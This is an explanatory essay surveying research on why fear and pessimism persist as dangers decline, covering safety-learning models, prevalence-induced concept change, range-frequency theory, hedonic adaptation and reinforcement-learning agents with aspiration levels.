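Suppose a traveller settles in a valley that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Lions never attack in a safe valley, and in a dangerous one they attack her on 2 per cent of days. A single attack proves the valley is dangerous, while each quiet day lowers the odds of danger by only 2 per cent. After 100 quiet days there is still a 12 per cent chance that the valley is dangerous. That chance falls below 1 per cent after 228 quiet days, and it never reaches zero. If lions in a dangerous valley attacked on only one day in 1,000, getting below 1 per cent would take more than 12 years. Rarer dangers therefore take longer to rule out by experience.

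In this example, an attack proves that a valley is dangerous only because safe valleys have no attacks. If safe valleys had one attack per 1,000 days, an attack would multiply the odds of danger by 20, and it would take about 156 quiet days to cancel that out.

The traveller's beliefs are as accurate as her evidence allows, so her slow learning is not a bias. If the valley is safe, she worries a little less each day. Slow learning can explain why fear outlasts a danger, but not why fear would grow. The traveller learns without taking any extra risk, since the quiet days come whatever she does, but often the only way to find out whether something is safe is to try it.

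### The fox that stops digging

Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, model an animal in that position. A fox comes across burrows one at a time. Each holds either a rabbit, worth 1 point, or a badger, worth −1 point. The fox can dig or walk away, and walking away scores zero.

A quarter of the burrows hold badgers in good territory, and three-quarters do in bad territory, so digging gains half a point on average in good territory and loses half a point in bad. The fox doesn't know which territory it lives in, and at the start both are equally likely. It also has a 5 per cent chance of dying before each new burrow, so later meals count for slightly less than the next one.

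Each badger the fox finds triples the odds that the territory is bad, and each rabbit cuts them to a third. After one badger, the probability of bad territory is 75 per cent, and the next dig will lose a quarter of a point on average. The fox should dig anyway, because a run of rabbits would reveal good territory that it could exploit for the rest of its life. Once it has found two more badgers than rabbits, the probability is 90 per cent and digging is no longer worth the risk. From then on the fox walks past every burrow, so it learns nothing more and its estimate never changes.

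Some foxes in good territory reach that point through bad luck. The chance that badgers there ever get one ahead of rabbits is a third, so the chance that they get two ahead is a ninth. This is why Meacham and Bergstrom find that after 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of foxes in good territory wrongly believe it is probably bad. Only 0.2 per cent of those in bad territory make the opposite mistake, because an overly hopeful fox keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

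These foxes are reasoning soundly. Each fox that gives up puts the probability that it is in bad territory at 90%, and nine in ten of them are right. If foxes followed a more hopeful rule, fewer of the unlucky ones would give up, but others would meet more badgers and the average score would fall. Meacham and Bergstrom compare the unlucky foxes to people who decide after an early failure that they can't sing, and then never sing again.

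In a second version of the model, the fox can listen before it digs. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in good territory but only slightly louder in bad territory. One burrow in five holds a badger in either territory, and a fox that digs one up now loses 19 points. After 20 burrows, 8.8 per cent of foxes in good territory wrongly think it is bad, and 4.5 per cent of those in bad territory wrongly think it is good. The imbalance is much smaller than before because a fox that walks away without digging still learns from what it heard, so it can correct a wrong belief.

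### What the model implies for comfortable people

Meacham and Bergstrom count it as a strength that only a minority of the foxes in their model become too fearful, since anxiety disorders also affect a minority of people. That makes the model less useful for explaining pessimism shared by much of a country, unless many people had the same bad luck at once, as they might in a recession. Unlike the foxes, people can also look up crime statistics.

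But the first version has an awkward implication for prosperous societies, because a fox with better alternatives gives up on good territory more easily. The zero for walking away stands for whatever else the fox can eat. Suppose that other food improves, so that walking away earns a quarter of a point. The fox should now give up as soon as badgers are one ahead, and a third of the foxes in good territory will wrongly do so, up from a ninth. Each of them loses less by leaving and is less sure that the territory is bad. If people resemble the foxes, it makes sense for them to stop testing their fears sooner when they are comfortable.

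Meacham and Bergstrom also mention, as a subject for later work, a case that looks even more like abundance, in which the badgers have died out but the foxes still behave as if there were some. A fox that never hears a loud noise might conclude that it lives where badgers are quiet and hard to detect.

In the second version, if the fox digs and finds a rabbit, its opinion of the territory doesn't change, because rabbits are equally common and equally loud in good and bad territory. But if it hears a noise halfway between a typical rabbit and a typical quiet badger and walks away, its odds that the territory is bad rise by about a quarter, since the noise could have been a quiet badger. With no badgers left, a cautious fox could therefore become more afraid by repeatedly walking away from slightly noisy rabbits. This is the closest any of these models comes to fear that grows because clear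 threats have gone. But it works only if the fox can't consider that badgers may be extinct, and people can consider such possibilities.

### Why old fears come back

Safety learning means learning that a cue or place no longer signals danger. Psychologists study it mainly through extinction. They play a tone with a shock until the tone alone causes fear, then keep playing it without the shock until the fear fades.

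Gilbert (2024) explains in *Threat, safety, safeness and social safeness 30 years on* that extinction, the fading of a learned fear, develops new pathways in the front of the brain instead of simply changing the threat system. These pathways hold the fear back without erasing it, so it can return when stress disrupts them.

Fear can also return after time has passed, when the person hears the tone in a different room, or after one unexpected shock. After extinction, the tone has two meanings, danger and safety, and the second depends more on when and where the person learned it.

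Stress can affect an old fear even when no extinction has taken place. UT Austin's *Stress heightens fear of threats from the past* (2017) describes an experiment in which people learned to associate a tone with a shock. Before hearing a range of tones, half of them put an arm in ice water, which raises levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Straight after the shocks, this made no significant difference, but a day later it made people more fearful and worse at identifying the tone that had come with the shock. A frightening week might similarly revive worries from an earlier crisis, although a tone in a laboratory is a much simpler threat than an economic collapse.

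Avoidance keeps extinction from starting. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, note that patients who avoid what they fear never confront their mistaken beliefs about it, which maintains the anxiety. They also warn that many laboratory tests instead measure how well people learn to avoid an unpleasant event that really is coming.

Safety behaviours, which are actions meant to prevent an imagined harm, have a similar effect. One of Gilbert's examples is sitting down to avoid a heart attack. If sitting down would have prevented the attack, surviving is just as likely whether or not the danger was real, so the person learns nothing from it. Exposure therapy has people face what they fear so they can find out what happens. Meacham and Bergstrom's model predicts that this should work, because a fox forced to dig would soon discover the rabbits.

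Researchers disagree about whether anxious people also learn differently from others. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* reviews studies in which anxious people learned unusually fast from bad outcomes, studies in which they had trouble adjusting when circumstances changed, and studies that found no link between anxiety and learning speed.

All this applies best to dangers that people can avoid. Parents who drive their child to school for fear of kidnappers see the child arrive safely every day, but they can't tell from this whether there are any kidnappers. More parents can do this in a rich society, because more of them have cars. The explanation applies less well to national decline, because people can't avoid the economy. Those who expect it to collapse keep seeing evidence of its condition in wages, prices and shops.

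### Stress without a threat

The explanations above all begin with a real or possible danger. The psychologists Jos Brosschot, Bart Verkuil and Julian Thayer think chronic stress often requires neither. In *Generalized Unsafety Theory of Stress* (2018), they argue that the body's stress response is on by default, and that the prefrontal cortex holds it back only while a person perceives safety, mostly without being aware of it. Someone who lacks information about safety will therefore stay stressed even if nothing threatens them.

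In *Stress science is looking in the wrong place with the wrong theory*, on the Leiden Psychology Blog, Brosschot disputes the familiar explanation that people react to small modern dangers as their ancestors reacted to tigers. He argues that an animal would gain nothing by reacting as strongly to small dangers as to large ones once the large ones had gone. He also thinks that our ancestors met predators only occasionally. In his view, researchers need to explain a moderately raised level of stress that lasts day and night, and quarrels or bad news are too brief and infrequent to account for it.

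Starlings become more wary when they have no water to bathe in, and a squid that has lost part of an arm flees sooner from a harmless object. Neither has met a new predator, but both would find it harder to escape from one. Cats in a new place calm down faster if they have a box to hide in. For evidence in people, Brosschot and colleagues point to loneliness, which goes with higher cortisol and lower heart rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats). They treat low variability as a sign that the prefrontal cortex is not inhibiting the stress response. They also cite a finding that babies' hearts speed up at new sights and sounds until their sixth month, whereas adults' hearts slow down.

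The animal studies are good evidence that vulnerability alone can raise vigilance. They don't show that the response is on by default, since losing part of an arm is itself a change that could switch it on. The human evidence is mostly correlational, and loneliness or obesity could affect the heart in other ways, as Brosschot and colleagues accept for obesity.

Some of the supporting evidence is also mixed:

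- Resting heart rate variability did not predict loneliness among the 120 healthy students in *Decreased self-reported receiving of social touch and social support predict loneliness*, though few of them may have been lonely for long.
- Anxious people often have low variability at rest, but *Heart rate variability change during a stressful cognitive task* notes that studies disagree about how it responds to stress.
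- The theory holds that natural surroundings offer more cues of safety than cities do. *Brief virtual nature exposure and acute stress* found inconclusive evidence that a short virtual visit to nature helps, but cites a replication at several sites in which people recovered from stress faster after seeing natural scenes than urban ones.

Stephen Porges disputes the theory's central claim that stress is the default. He argues in *Polyvagal Theory* that a safe state keeps older defensive circuits under control until a threat is detected. However, Kase (2026), a therapist who defends polyvagal theory in *Significant, Not Sacred*, reports that Paul Grossman and 38 co-signatories have declared the theory "untenable".

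The disagreement matters most when there are no cues of either danger or safety. Brosschot and colleagues expect people to be stressed in that situation, while the positivity offset suggests they will feel mildly good. A defender of Brosschot's theory could reply that volunteers in a psychology laboratory already feel safe. But if perceived safety is almost entirely unconscious, as the theory holds, researchers can't simply ask people about it. They have to infer it from signs such as heart rate variability, which makes it hard to see what result would count against the theory. In *Ever at the ready for events that never happen* (2017), Brosschot placed the idea in the "more speculative corner" of his work, and Leiden University's *Exposed to events that never happen* describes the understanding of safety factors as "at a very early stage".

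### Whether abundance makes people feel safe

If the theory is right, prosperity will calm people only when it provides the cues they need. Gilbert distinguishes safety, the absence of threat, from what he calls safeness, the presence of people one trusts to help. A socially anxious guest who gets through a party without embarrassing himself has achieved safety, whereas a guest who feels safeness arrives expecting to enjoy it.

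People can feel less safe even when they are in less danger. Gilbert describes soldiers who become more anxious after coming home from combat because they are no longer with the comrades who made them feel secure. This account is based on clinical observation, and the after-effects of combat could also explain the anxiety.

Brosschot and colleagues agree that human safety signals are mainly social and that people learn many of them. *Stress?*, on the Leiden Psychology Blog, describes Brosschot's first talk to an audience of professors he didn't know. He was never in physical danger, but he was too frightened to eat lunch beforehand. A friendly chat with some of the professors on the way to the hall removed nearly all his stress.

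Abundance doesn't reliably supply these safety cues. People can use money to visit relatives, but also to live alone. Brosschot and colleagues list low status among the conditions that keep the stress response on, and economic growth can't give everyone high status because status depends on rank.

Whether modern life has become more predictable is less clear. Insurance and dependable electricity make next week easier to predict, but new technology can make the next decade harder to predict. Brosschot and colleagues suggest that rapidly changing rules and the loss of shared rituals make modern society less predictable, but they omit the evidence because of limited space. They also suspect that people stay slightly on edge in cities because strangers own most of what they see there, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

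So prosperity may leave many people tense. But to explain societal pessimism, that tension would have to make them gloomy about their country. In Globig and colleagues' factory game, a threat only removed people's optimism. If tension does make people gloomy about their country, lonely people and those of low status should be gloomier about it than their better-connected neighbours. They should probably be gloomier about their own lives too, which would leave the gap between personal and societal pessimism unexplained.

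## How the idea of a threat widens as threats become rare

People in a safe country could keep feeling threatened if they began to count milder things as threats once serious ones became rare. Psychologists call this shift prevalence-induced concept change. People could then miss progress that benefits them, because their standards would become stricter as conditions improved.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) gave the effect its name and provides the best-known evidence for it. The paper reports seven experiments, with data from 342 Harvard students.

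### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and pressed a key to show whether they thought each dot was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, that share was 50 per cent for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 40, 28, 16 and finally 6 per cent from dot 351 onwards.

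Students who kept seeing plenty of blue dots judged each colour the same way at the end as at the start. Those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Their judgements changed only for the ambiguous colours, not for the very purple dots.

| Study | Students | What they judged | What the researchers changed | Result when blue dots, threats or unethical proposals became rare |
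|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots became rarer | More ambiguous dots called blue |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | Students knew that blue would become rarer | Same |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | Some students had instructions to be consistent, with or without a prize | Same, but weaker with a prize |
| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | Blue fell suddenly for some students | Same |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | Blue rose from 6 to 50 per cent | (Blue became common: fewer ambiguous dots called blue) |
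| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | Threatening faces fell from 50 to 6 per cent | More neutral faces called threats |
| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | Unethical proposals fell from 33 to 4 per cent | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

In the third study, the shift was hard to resist. Asking students to answer consistently didn't help, and the estimated shift was about a quarter larger with the instruction than without it. When the researchers also offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students, the estimated shift was about 30 per cent smaller than with no instruction. A chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, so a larger prize might have done more.

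The sixth study comes closest to the popular explanation of pessimism. The researchers took computer-generated faces that other people had rated very threatening or not threatening at all, and blended them into a series of 60. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In the last study, students acted as members of an ethics board. One of the ambiguous proposals was to give people a plant that supposedly relieved itching but really caused it.

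The samples were small and the participants were similar to one another, but each student made hundreds of judgements, and the shift appeared in every experiment. The researchers also recruited until the end of term without looking at the data, so they could not have stopped when the results happened to look favourable.

Levari and colleagues suggest that widening concepts "may be one source" of the common belief that the world is getting worse. They add that organisations set up to reduce a social problem may fail to see their own success.

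However, the researchers never asked students whether threatening faces had become more or less common. The second study suggests that people can widen their idea of something even when they know it is becoming rarer, so a wider concept of threat does not necessarily mean that people believe things are getting worse.

### Judging by comparison

One influential explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. It holds that people judge an item in two ways at once: by where it lies between the lowest and highest they have seen, and by how many of the others it exceeds. In symbols,

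J = wR + (1 − w)F,

where J is the judgement, R is the item's position in the range from 0 to 1, F is the share of other items below it, and w is the weight given to the range.

Suppose a woman has 11 encounters with strangers, which we score for harm from 0 (a greeting) to 10 (a violent attack). She gives range and frequency equal weight and calls an encounter a threat if J is above 0.5. At first she has one encounter with each score. A shove in a queue, which scores 4, is four-tenths of the way up the range and worse than four of the other ten encounters, so J is 0.4 and she doesn't count it as a threat.

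The table shows what happens as her town becomes safer.

| Harm scores of her 11 encounters | R for the shove | F for the shove | J for the shove | Encounters scoring above 5 | Encounters she calls threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 4 |

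When serious incidents become rare, she starts to count the shove as a threat because it is now worse than most of what she sees. She still notices threats fall from five to three, but by a fixed standard they would have fallen from five to one.

When the last violent attack disappears, the top of her range drops from 10 to 5, and she counts four threats instead of three. This is the closest the theory comes to predicting that abundance will look threatening. The count rises only if the attack drops out of the comparison altogether, and someone who remembers it, or hears about other attacks on the news, may still use an attack as the top of the range.

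Levari tested the theory in 2022 by making blue rarer while extending the range of blues, so that ambiguous colours kept the same relative position. This reduced or eliminated the shift (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025, *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*). The theory predicts this result. If the one attack in the second row scored 20 instead of 10, J for the shove would fall to 0.5, and she would no longer call it a threat.

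*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour shift in two experiments. It found that a rival to range-frequency theory, in which people keep adjusting the threshold for their answers, could also predict the shift's size and timing. In a separate task, people rated how similar colours were without naming them, and those ratings also changed when one colour was much more common. The shift may therefore involve more than a change in how people use the word "blue".

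### When people miss rare things instead

Research on visual search usually finds the opposite of concept change. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Zsido and colleagues found this with pictures of snakes. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran a simulated airport screening task in which the miss rate rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50 to 2 per cent. If the same thing happened with social dangers, people in safe countries would be complacent.

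Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the way people's judgements shift when something becomes rarer depends on whether they learn if their answers are right. They showed coloured dots to 51 people, each of whom did the task both with and without feedback. After 200 dots, the share of blue ones fell from 50 to 10 per cent. People then called fewer dots blue than before when they had feedback, but more when they did not.

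Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are answering "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. People with feedback can see their mistakes. Suppose someone gets a tenth of the blue dots and a tenth of the purple ones wrong. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, they miss five blue dots and call five purple dots blue. If only ten are blue, they miss one blue dot and call nine purple dots blue, so the obvious correction is to say "blue" less often.

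A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave a similar result, except that people who received feedback first did not widen their category when the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept the cautious standard they had just learned. In other tests, changing the pair of colours or the way people responded did not reverse the effect.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended this to a search for a letter T among Ls. In that study, 106 people received feedback and 98 did not. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers real dashboard videos, each lasting a third of a second, and asked whether they saw a hazard, such as a pedestrian or a braking car.

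| Task | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | Fewer dots called blue | More dots called blue |
| Rounded and bumpy shapes | Fewer shapes called rounded | More shapes called rounded, unless people had feedback first |
| Letter search | More misses | More false alarms, no reliable change in misses |
| Road hazards | Misses rose from 18 to 40 per cent | No reliable change |

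In the road study, hazards appeared in either 50 or 4 per cent of the videos. Drivers who received feedback also raised fewer false alarms when hazards were rare (1.4 per cent) than when they were common (8.6 per cent). When Kosovicheva and colleagues lowered the share of videos with hazards from 10 to 1 per cent in another experiment, misses rose from 37 to 57 per cent, and warning drivers about the effect made no significant difference. Each experiment or group had only 16 drivers, and at 1 per cent each driver saw five hazards, so the exact figures are uncertain.

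Removing feedback stopped the drivers from missing more hazards, but it didn't widen their idea of a hazard. One reason may be that they had a fairly clear definition of a hazard as anything that would require a driver to respond. They also knew that hazards would be rare and saw their overall accuracy every 60 trials. The students in the original experiments had no such clear definition, because there is no exact boundary between purple and blue.

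Concept change should therefore be strongest for vague ideas that events rarely correct. People who expect a burglary can see that none has happened, but no event can show them that their definition of "bullying" or "extremism" is too broad or too narrow. Even professionals may seldom learn whether their judgments were right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper on how security staff check identity documents, notes that a human screener would be unnecessary if anyone knew the right answer each time.

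People may be gloomier about their country than about their own lives partly because they often find out whether a personal worry was justified, but get much less feedback on their beliefs about the country. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

### Bodies, mental illness and a neural network

Later studies have looked for concept change in more realistic judgements, with mixed results. In a 2022 experiment by Sean Devine and colleagues, 419 young women judged whether computer-generated female bodies were overweight. Women who saw the share of thin bodies rise from 50 to 94 per cent became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. The researchers also predicted changes in how the women judged their own bodies, but found no support for this prediction.

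Clearer Thinking, which runs a project replicating published psychology experiments, repeated the study with 201 women and did not find the effect. The estimate was in the expected direction but only about a seventh as large as the original. Clearer Thinking doesn't count this as strong evidence against concept change, because the design made the effect hard to detect. The researchers had put the line between "thin" and "overweight" at a body mass index of about 20, well inside the normal range, so the truly ambiguous bodies, between about 23 and 32, fell in the "overweight" group, which became rare. In the last 200 trials of the replication, only 51 of the 20,000 bodies shown to the women for whom that group became rare were in the ambiguous range.

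The same flaw weakens the original study's result. Women in its changing group called that body overweight 25 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in the stable group, but the higher figure comes from only 80 presentations.

In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) adapted the ethics-board experiment. They asked 138 students in Germany whether each of 240 short descriptions was a sign of mental illness. Some described clear signs, such as being unable to tell what is real, and others described ambiguous ones, such as having few social contacts and tending to withdraw. As clear cases fell from 33 to 4 per cent of the descriptions, students became somewhat more likely to see illness in the rest.

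The researchers call the effect small, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.02). They estimated that an experiment of this size would detect such an effect only about 65 per cent of the time, so they called for a larger replication.

Albrecht and Spektor reasoned that if concept change follows from learning how often things occur, a simple learning machine should show it too. They trained a small neural network with a short-term memory on 500 items split evenly between two categories, then on 500 in which one category made up only 10 per cent. When they tested it on a similarly uneven set, it recognised nearly all the common items but only 61 per cent of the rare ones. The network had narrowed the rare category, the opposite of what Levari's students did.

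This suggests that concept change isn't an automatic result of learning frequencies, but it is weaker evidence about people, because the network received the correct answer for every item during training. Some people in Lyu's experiments similarly had feedback first. Of these, the ones who judged shapes didn't widen their category afterwards either, although the ones who judged dots did.

### From minutes in a laboratory to decades in a society

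The proposed link between these experiments and social change is concept creep, a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam. Haslam argued in 2016 that psychology's concepts of harm, such as abuse, bullying, trauma, addiction, prejudice and mental disorder, had expanded to cover milder cases. Levari and colleagues add the example of aggression. In 1960, Webster's dictionary defined it as "an unprovoked attack or invasion", but some people now use the word for making too little eye contact or asking someone where they are from.

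The two patterns are strikingly similar, but they may have different causes. A concept can widen because campaigners argue for it, because a new law needs a broader definition, or because researchers discover that something does more harm than they thought. To show that rarity is the cause, researchers would have to find that concepts widened after the original harms declined, and faster where the decline was steeper. They could also test whether ideas of violence narrow during a war or a crime wave, as the fifth dot study implies they should.

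Another difficulty is the short timescale. A student could judge 1,000 dots in a single session, and the relevant comparison was with the last few hundred. Albrecht and Spektor say it is unclear whether the shift permanently restructures a concept or depends on what a person has just seen. People's answers also tend to depend on the last few items they saw and the answers they gave, even when nothing is becoming rarer. If that carry-over causes most of the shift, we may learn little from it about an idea that people have held for 30 years.

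The students also saw every item themselves, whereas citizens learn about most violence from other people and the media. Violence can therefore become rarer without seeming rarer to them, and in that case concept change would not start.

Some people may also resist this widening. In a study of 81 people, Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, found that those who were more confident in their judgements before a category became rare raised fewer false alarms afterwards. They also cite earlier evidence that older adults are not susceptible. Like Neta's findings on ambiguous faces, this would predict less societal pessimism among older people.

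A shift that most people share won't cancel out in a large population. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people missed an average of 51 per cent of targets when targets made up a tenth of the items. Pooling more people's answers usually reduced errors, but it didn't here because the typical person was more likely than not to miss a target. The study concerned misses, but the same arithmetic applies to false alarms.

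Even if concepts do widen over decades, this would mostly hide an improvement. Things would seem to be getting worse only if people also compared today's count under the wide definition with the past count under the narrow one. Suppose a school had 50 beatings and 200 cruel insults in 1990, and has 10 beatings and 100 insults today. If teachers recorded only beatings as bullying in 1990 and now record both, recorded bullying has risen from 50 to 110, although beatings have fallen by 80 per cent and insults by half.

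People can easily make mistakes like this with official figures, and perhaps with memories. But these mistakes come from comparing two different measures, and could happen whatever caused the definition to change.

### When a wider standard is right

Widening a concept is not always a mistake. Levari and colleagues say that a shopper can sensibly accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because assaults have become rare. They take no position on whether the widening of concepts such as aggression, trauma and prejudice is good or bad.

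Some of the widening looks like moral progress. Teachers in many schools once beat children as a normal punishment, and people who now call that violence perceive it correctly. A society that has brought its murder rate down can also pay attention to cruelty it used to ignore. People with these standards may be right that a lot is still wrong, and would be mistaken only if they concluded that more is wrong than before.

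Wider concepts can help some people and harm others. Speerforck and colleagues suggest that a broad idea of mental illness may encourage people to seek help and reduce stigma. It may also turn ordinary unhappiness into a medical problem and make people with severe illnesses seem even more different by comparison.

The effect appeared even with blue dots, which are harmless, so it does not require a negativity bias or an evolved threat detector. Levari and colleagues suggest that the brain judges the value of most things by comparison, and that the need to hold a concept constant may be fairly recent. This is an evolutionary mismatch argument, but it concerns comparison in general rather than fear.

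The process should also work on good things. When blue dots became common, students became stricter about what counted as blue. If people judge comfort and good luck the same way, those in a prosperous country should need more of either before they count it as good.

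## Why people get used to gains and resist losses

People may also value their comforts less because they have got used to them. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the fading of pleasure or distress after circumstances change. It would explain why, as Diamandis and Kotler complain, people soon stop thinking of new technologies as miracles. Loss aversion could then leave people afraid of losing things they no longer enjoy much.

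### The hedonic treadmill

The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the best-known image of adaptation, the treadmill, in 1971. They argued that people judge their circumstances against a reference point, the level that separates gains from losses, and that this point drifts towards whatever people already have. People must therefore keep getting more to go on feeling better off, just as someone on a treadmill must keep walking to stay in place.

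Suppose a man's pay rises from £30,000 to £40,000, and each year his reference point moves half the remaining distance to his new pay. The rise feels like £10,000 in the first year, £5,000 in the second and only £625 in the fifth.

The most famous evidence is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who lived in the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the neighbours rated theirs at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure than the neighbours in everyday events, such as talking with a friend. The researchers had expected this because they thought ordinary pleasures would seem dull compared with the thrill of winning.

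Popular accounts often add that the accident victims were as happy as the winners. In fact they averaged 2.96, about a point lower.

The study is weak evidence for a theory. With 22 people in each group, it was likely to detect a difference between winners and neighbours only if the difference was very large, at about 0.85 standard deviations. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, records that 48 per cent of the winners approached did not take part, and that some of those who did had won as little as $50,000. The researchers also did not measure anyone's happiness before the win or the accident, so they could not show that it had returned to its earlier level.

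### What people adapt to, and what they don't

Larger studies have found that money can have lasting effects. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the difference lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

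Much of the increase in life satisfaction seems to have come from satisfaction with money. A winner asked to assess her life may think of her savings, but she probably doesn't think of them while washing up. People can therefore stop feeling a gain from day to day and still appreciate it when asked about their lives. The claim that people don't notice abundance fits this better than the claim that they don't value it.

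Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, show that adaptation depends on the kind of change. Andrew Clark and colleagues followed Germans through 20 yearly surveys and reported in 2008 that life satisfaction returned to roughly its earlier level after marriage, divorce, the birth of a child and the death of a spouse. But men who became and stayed unemployed did not adapt much. Richard Lucas found that severe disability also lowered life satisfaction for years, which contradicts the popular version of the 1978 study.

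Rafael Di Tella and colleagues also analyzed German data, covering 7,812 people, and found that the benefit of a higher income faded over four years, while the benefit of a higher-status job did not. This seems to conflict with the Swedish result. A lottery is the better test of money itself, because winners are chosen by luck, whereas a pay rise may come with longer hours. But most people in rich countries became richer through rising pay rather than prizes.

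### Why happiness might need a moving reference point

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) offer an evolutionary explanation for adaptation. They treat happiness as a tool for ranking choices and assume it has two limits. The brain can produce only a certain range of happiness, and a person cannot tell two options apart if the happiness she expects from them is too similar.

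Imagine a forager choosing between two trees. In the dry season, the better tree yields 25 kilos of fruit a day on average and the other yields 22. Each day's harvest varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 kilos. In the rainy season, both trees yield 50 kilos more a day. The forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she can't tell the trees apart if the average happiness she gets from each differs by less than 0.05.

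The table compares three ways of turning fruit into happiness.

| Rule for happiness | Dry season, better tree | Dry season, worse tree | Rainy season, better tree | Rainy season, worse tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 (no fruit) to 1 (100 kilos) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 1 for at least 25 kilos, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 for at least 25 kilos in the dry season or 75 in the rainy season, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

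The steady rule is no use to her because it separates the trees by only 0.03. A jump at 25 kilos works well in the dry season but fails in the rainy one, when almost every harvest is above 25 and both trees make her perfectly happy. Raising the reference point to 75 kilos lets her tell the trees apart again. It also brings her average happiness at the better tree back to 0.5, even though she gathers three times as much fruit.

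Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, a sudden jump like this is the best possible rule. As the smallest difference a person can perceive shrinks towards zero, the best place for the jump approaches the harvest she should expect from her best choice. Her own past harvests help to predict that figure. So do her neighbours' harvests, because good weather helps everyone. In one version of the model, the reference point is

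own harvest yesterday + neighbours' average today − neighbours' average yesterday.

If a forager and her neighbours all gathered 25 kilos yesterday and the neighbours gather 30 today, she needs 30 to be happy. But if they stay at 30 and she stays at 25, her reference point returns to 25 tomorrow, because she gets used to being behind just as she would have got used to being ahead.

The argument shows that a moving reference point would have been useful, but not that selection produced one. The model's all-or-nothing happiness is also unrealistic, though Rayo and Becker get a smoother curve if they assume that extreme happiness and misery use up resources. Expected happiness in the model is the same in every period, however much people have, so it gives a reason why abundance might not make people happier, but not why it should make them gloomier.

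### Discontented machines

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, propose a different benefit of adaptation and comparison, which is that they help an animal learn. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Their agents learned from

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, Q is roughly what it had learned to expect from that action, and ρ is an aspiration level, a reference point the researchers chose. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each part counts. The researchers treated f as the agent's happiness but judged the agent's success by its total reward.

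In one test, an agent moved around a seven-by-seven grid and earned 1 point for each step it spent on the square with food. In some runs the food stayed in one place for 2,500 steps, and in others it moved every 1,250 steps during a life of 5,000 steps.

| What the agent learned from | Average points when food stayed put | Average points when food moved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1,322 | 840 |
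| Reward compared with expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Reward compared with aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

An agent that learns from reward alone gets no penalty for an empty square, so it may return to one it has already visited. With an aspiration level of 0.95, each empty square scores −0.95. This disappointment pushes the agent to try new squares and to leave the old spot sooner when the food moves.

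Dissatisfaction was less useful when all the options were good. Dubey and colleagues offered agents ten options, of which the best gave 1 point on average and the others between 0.87 and 0.97. Over 5,000 choices, agents that compared their rewards with a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 points earned 4,786 points, while agents that made no comparison earned 4,792. The comparing agents received about 0.96 points per choice, so they fell about 2.5 points short of their aspiration each time. The researchers liken this to the rapid growth of modern consumer choice.

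When the value of the options kept changing, agents did best by raising their aspiration level at every step. They earned about 7 per cent more than agents that made no comparison, but they became less and less satisfied.

These results depend on aspiration levels that the researchers picked because they worked well. Agents can also be encouraged to explore without dissatisfaction. In a task with ten options of more varied quality, a standard method that favours options the agent knows little about earned more than any of the comparing agents. Dubey and colleagues also acknowledge that calling f "happiness" is a simplification, because wanting something is different from enjoying it.

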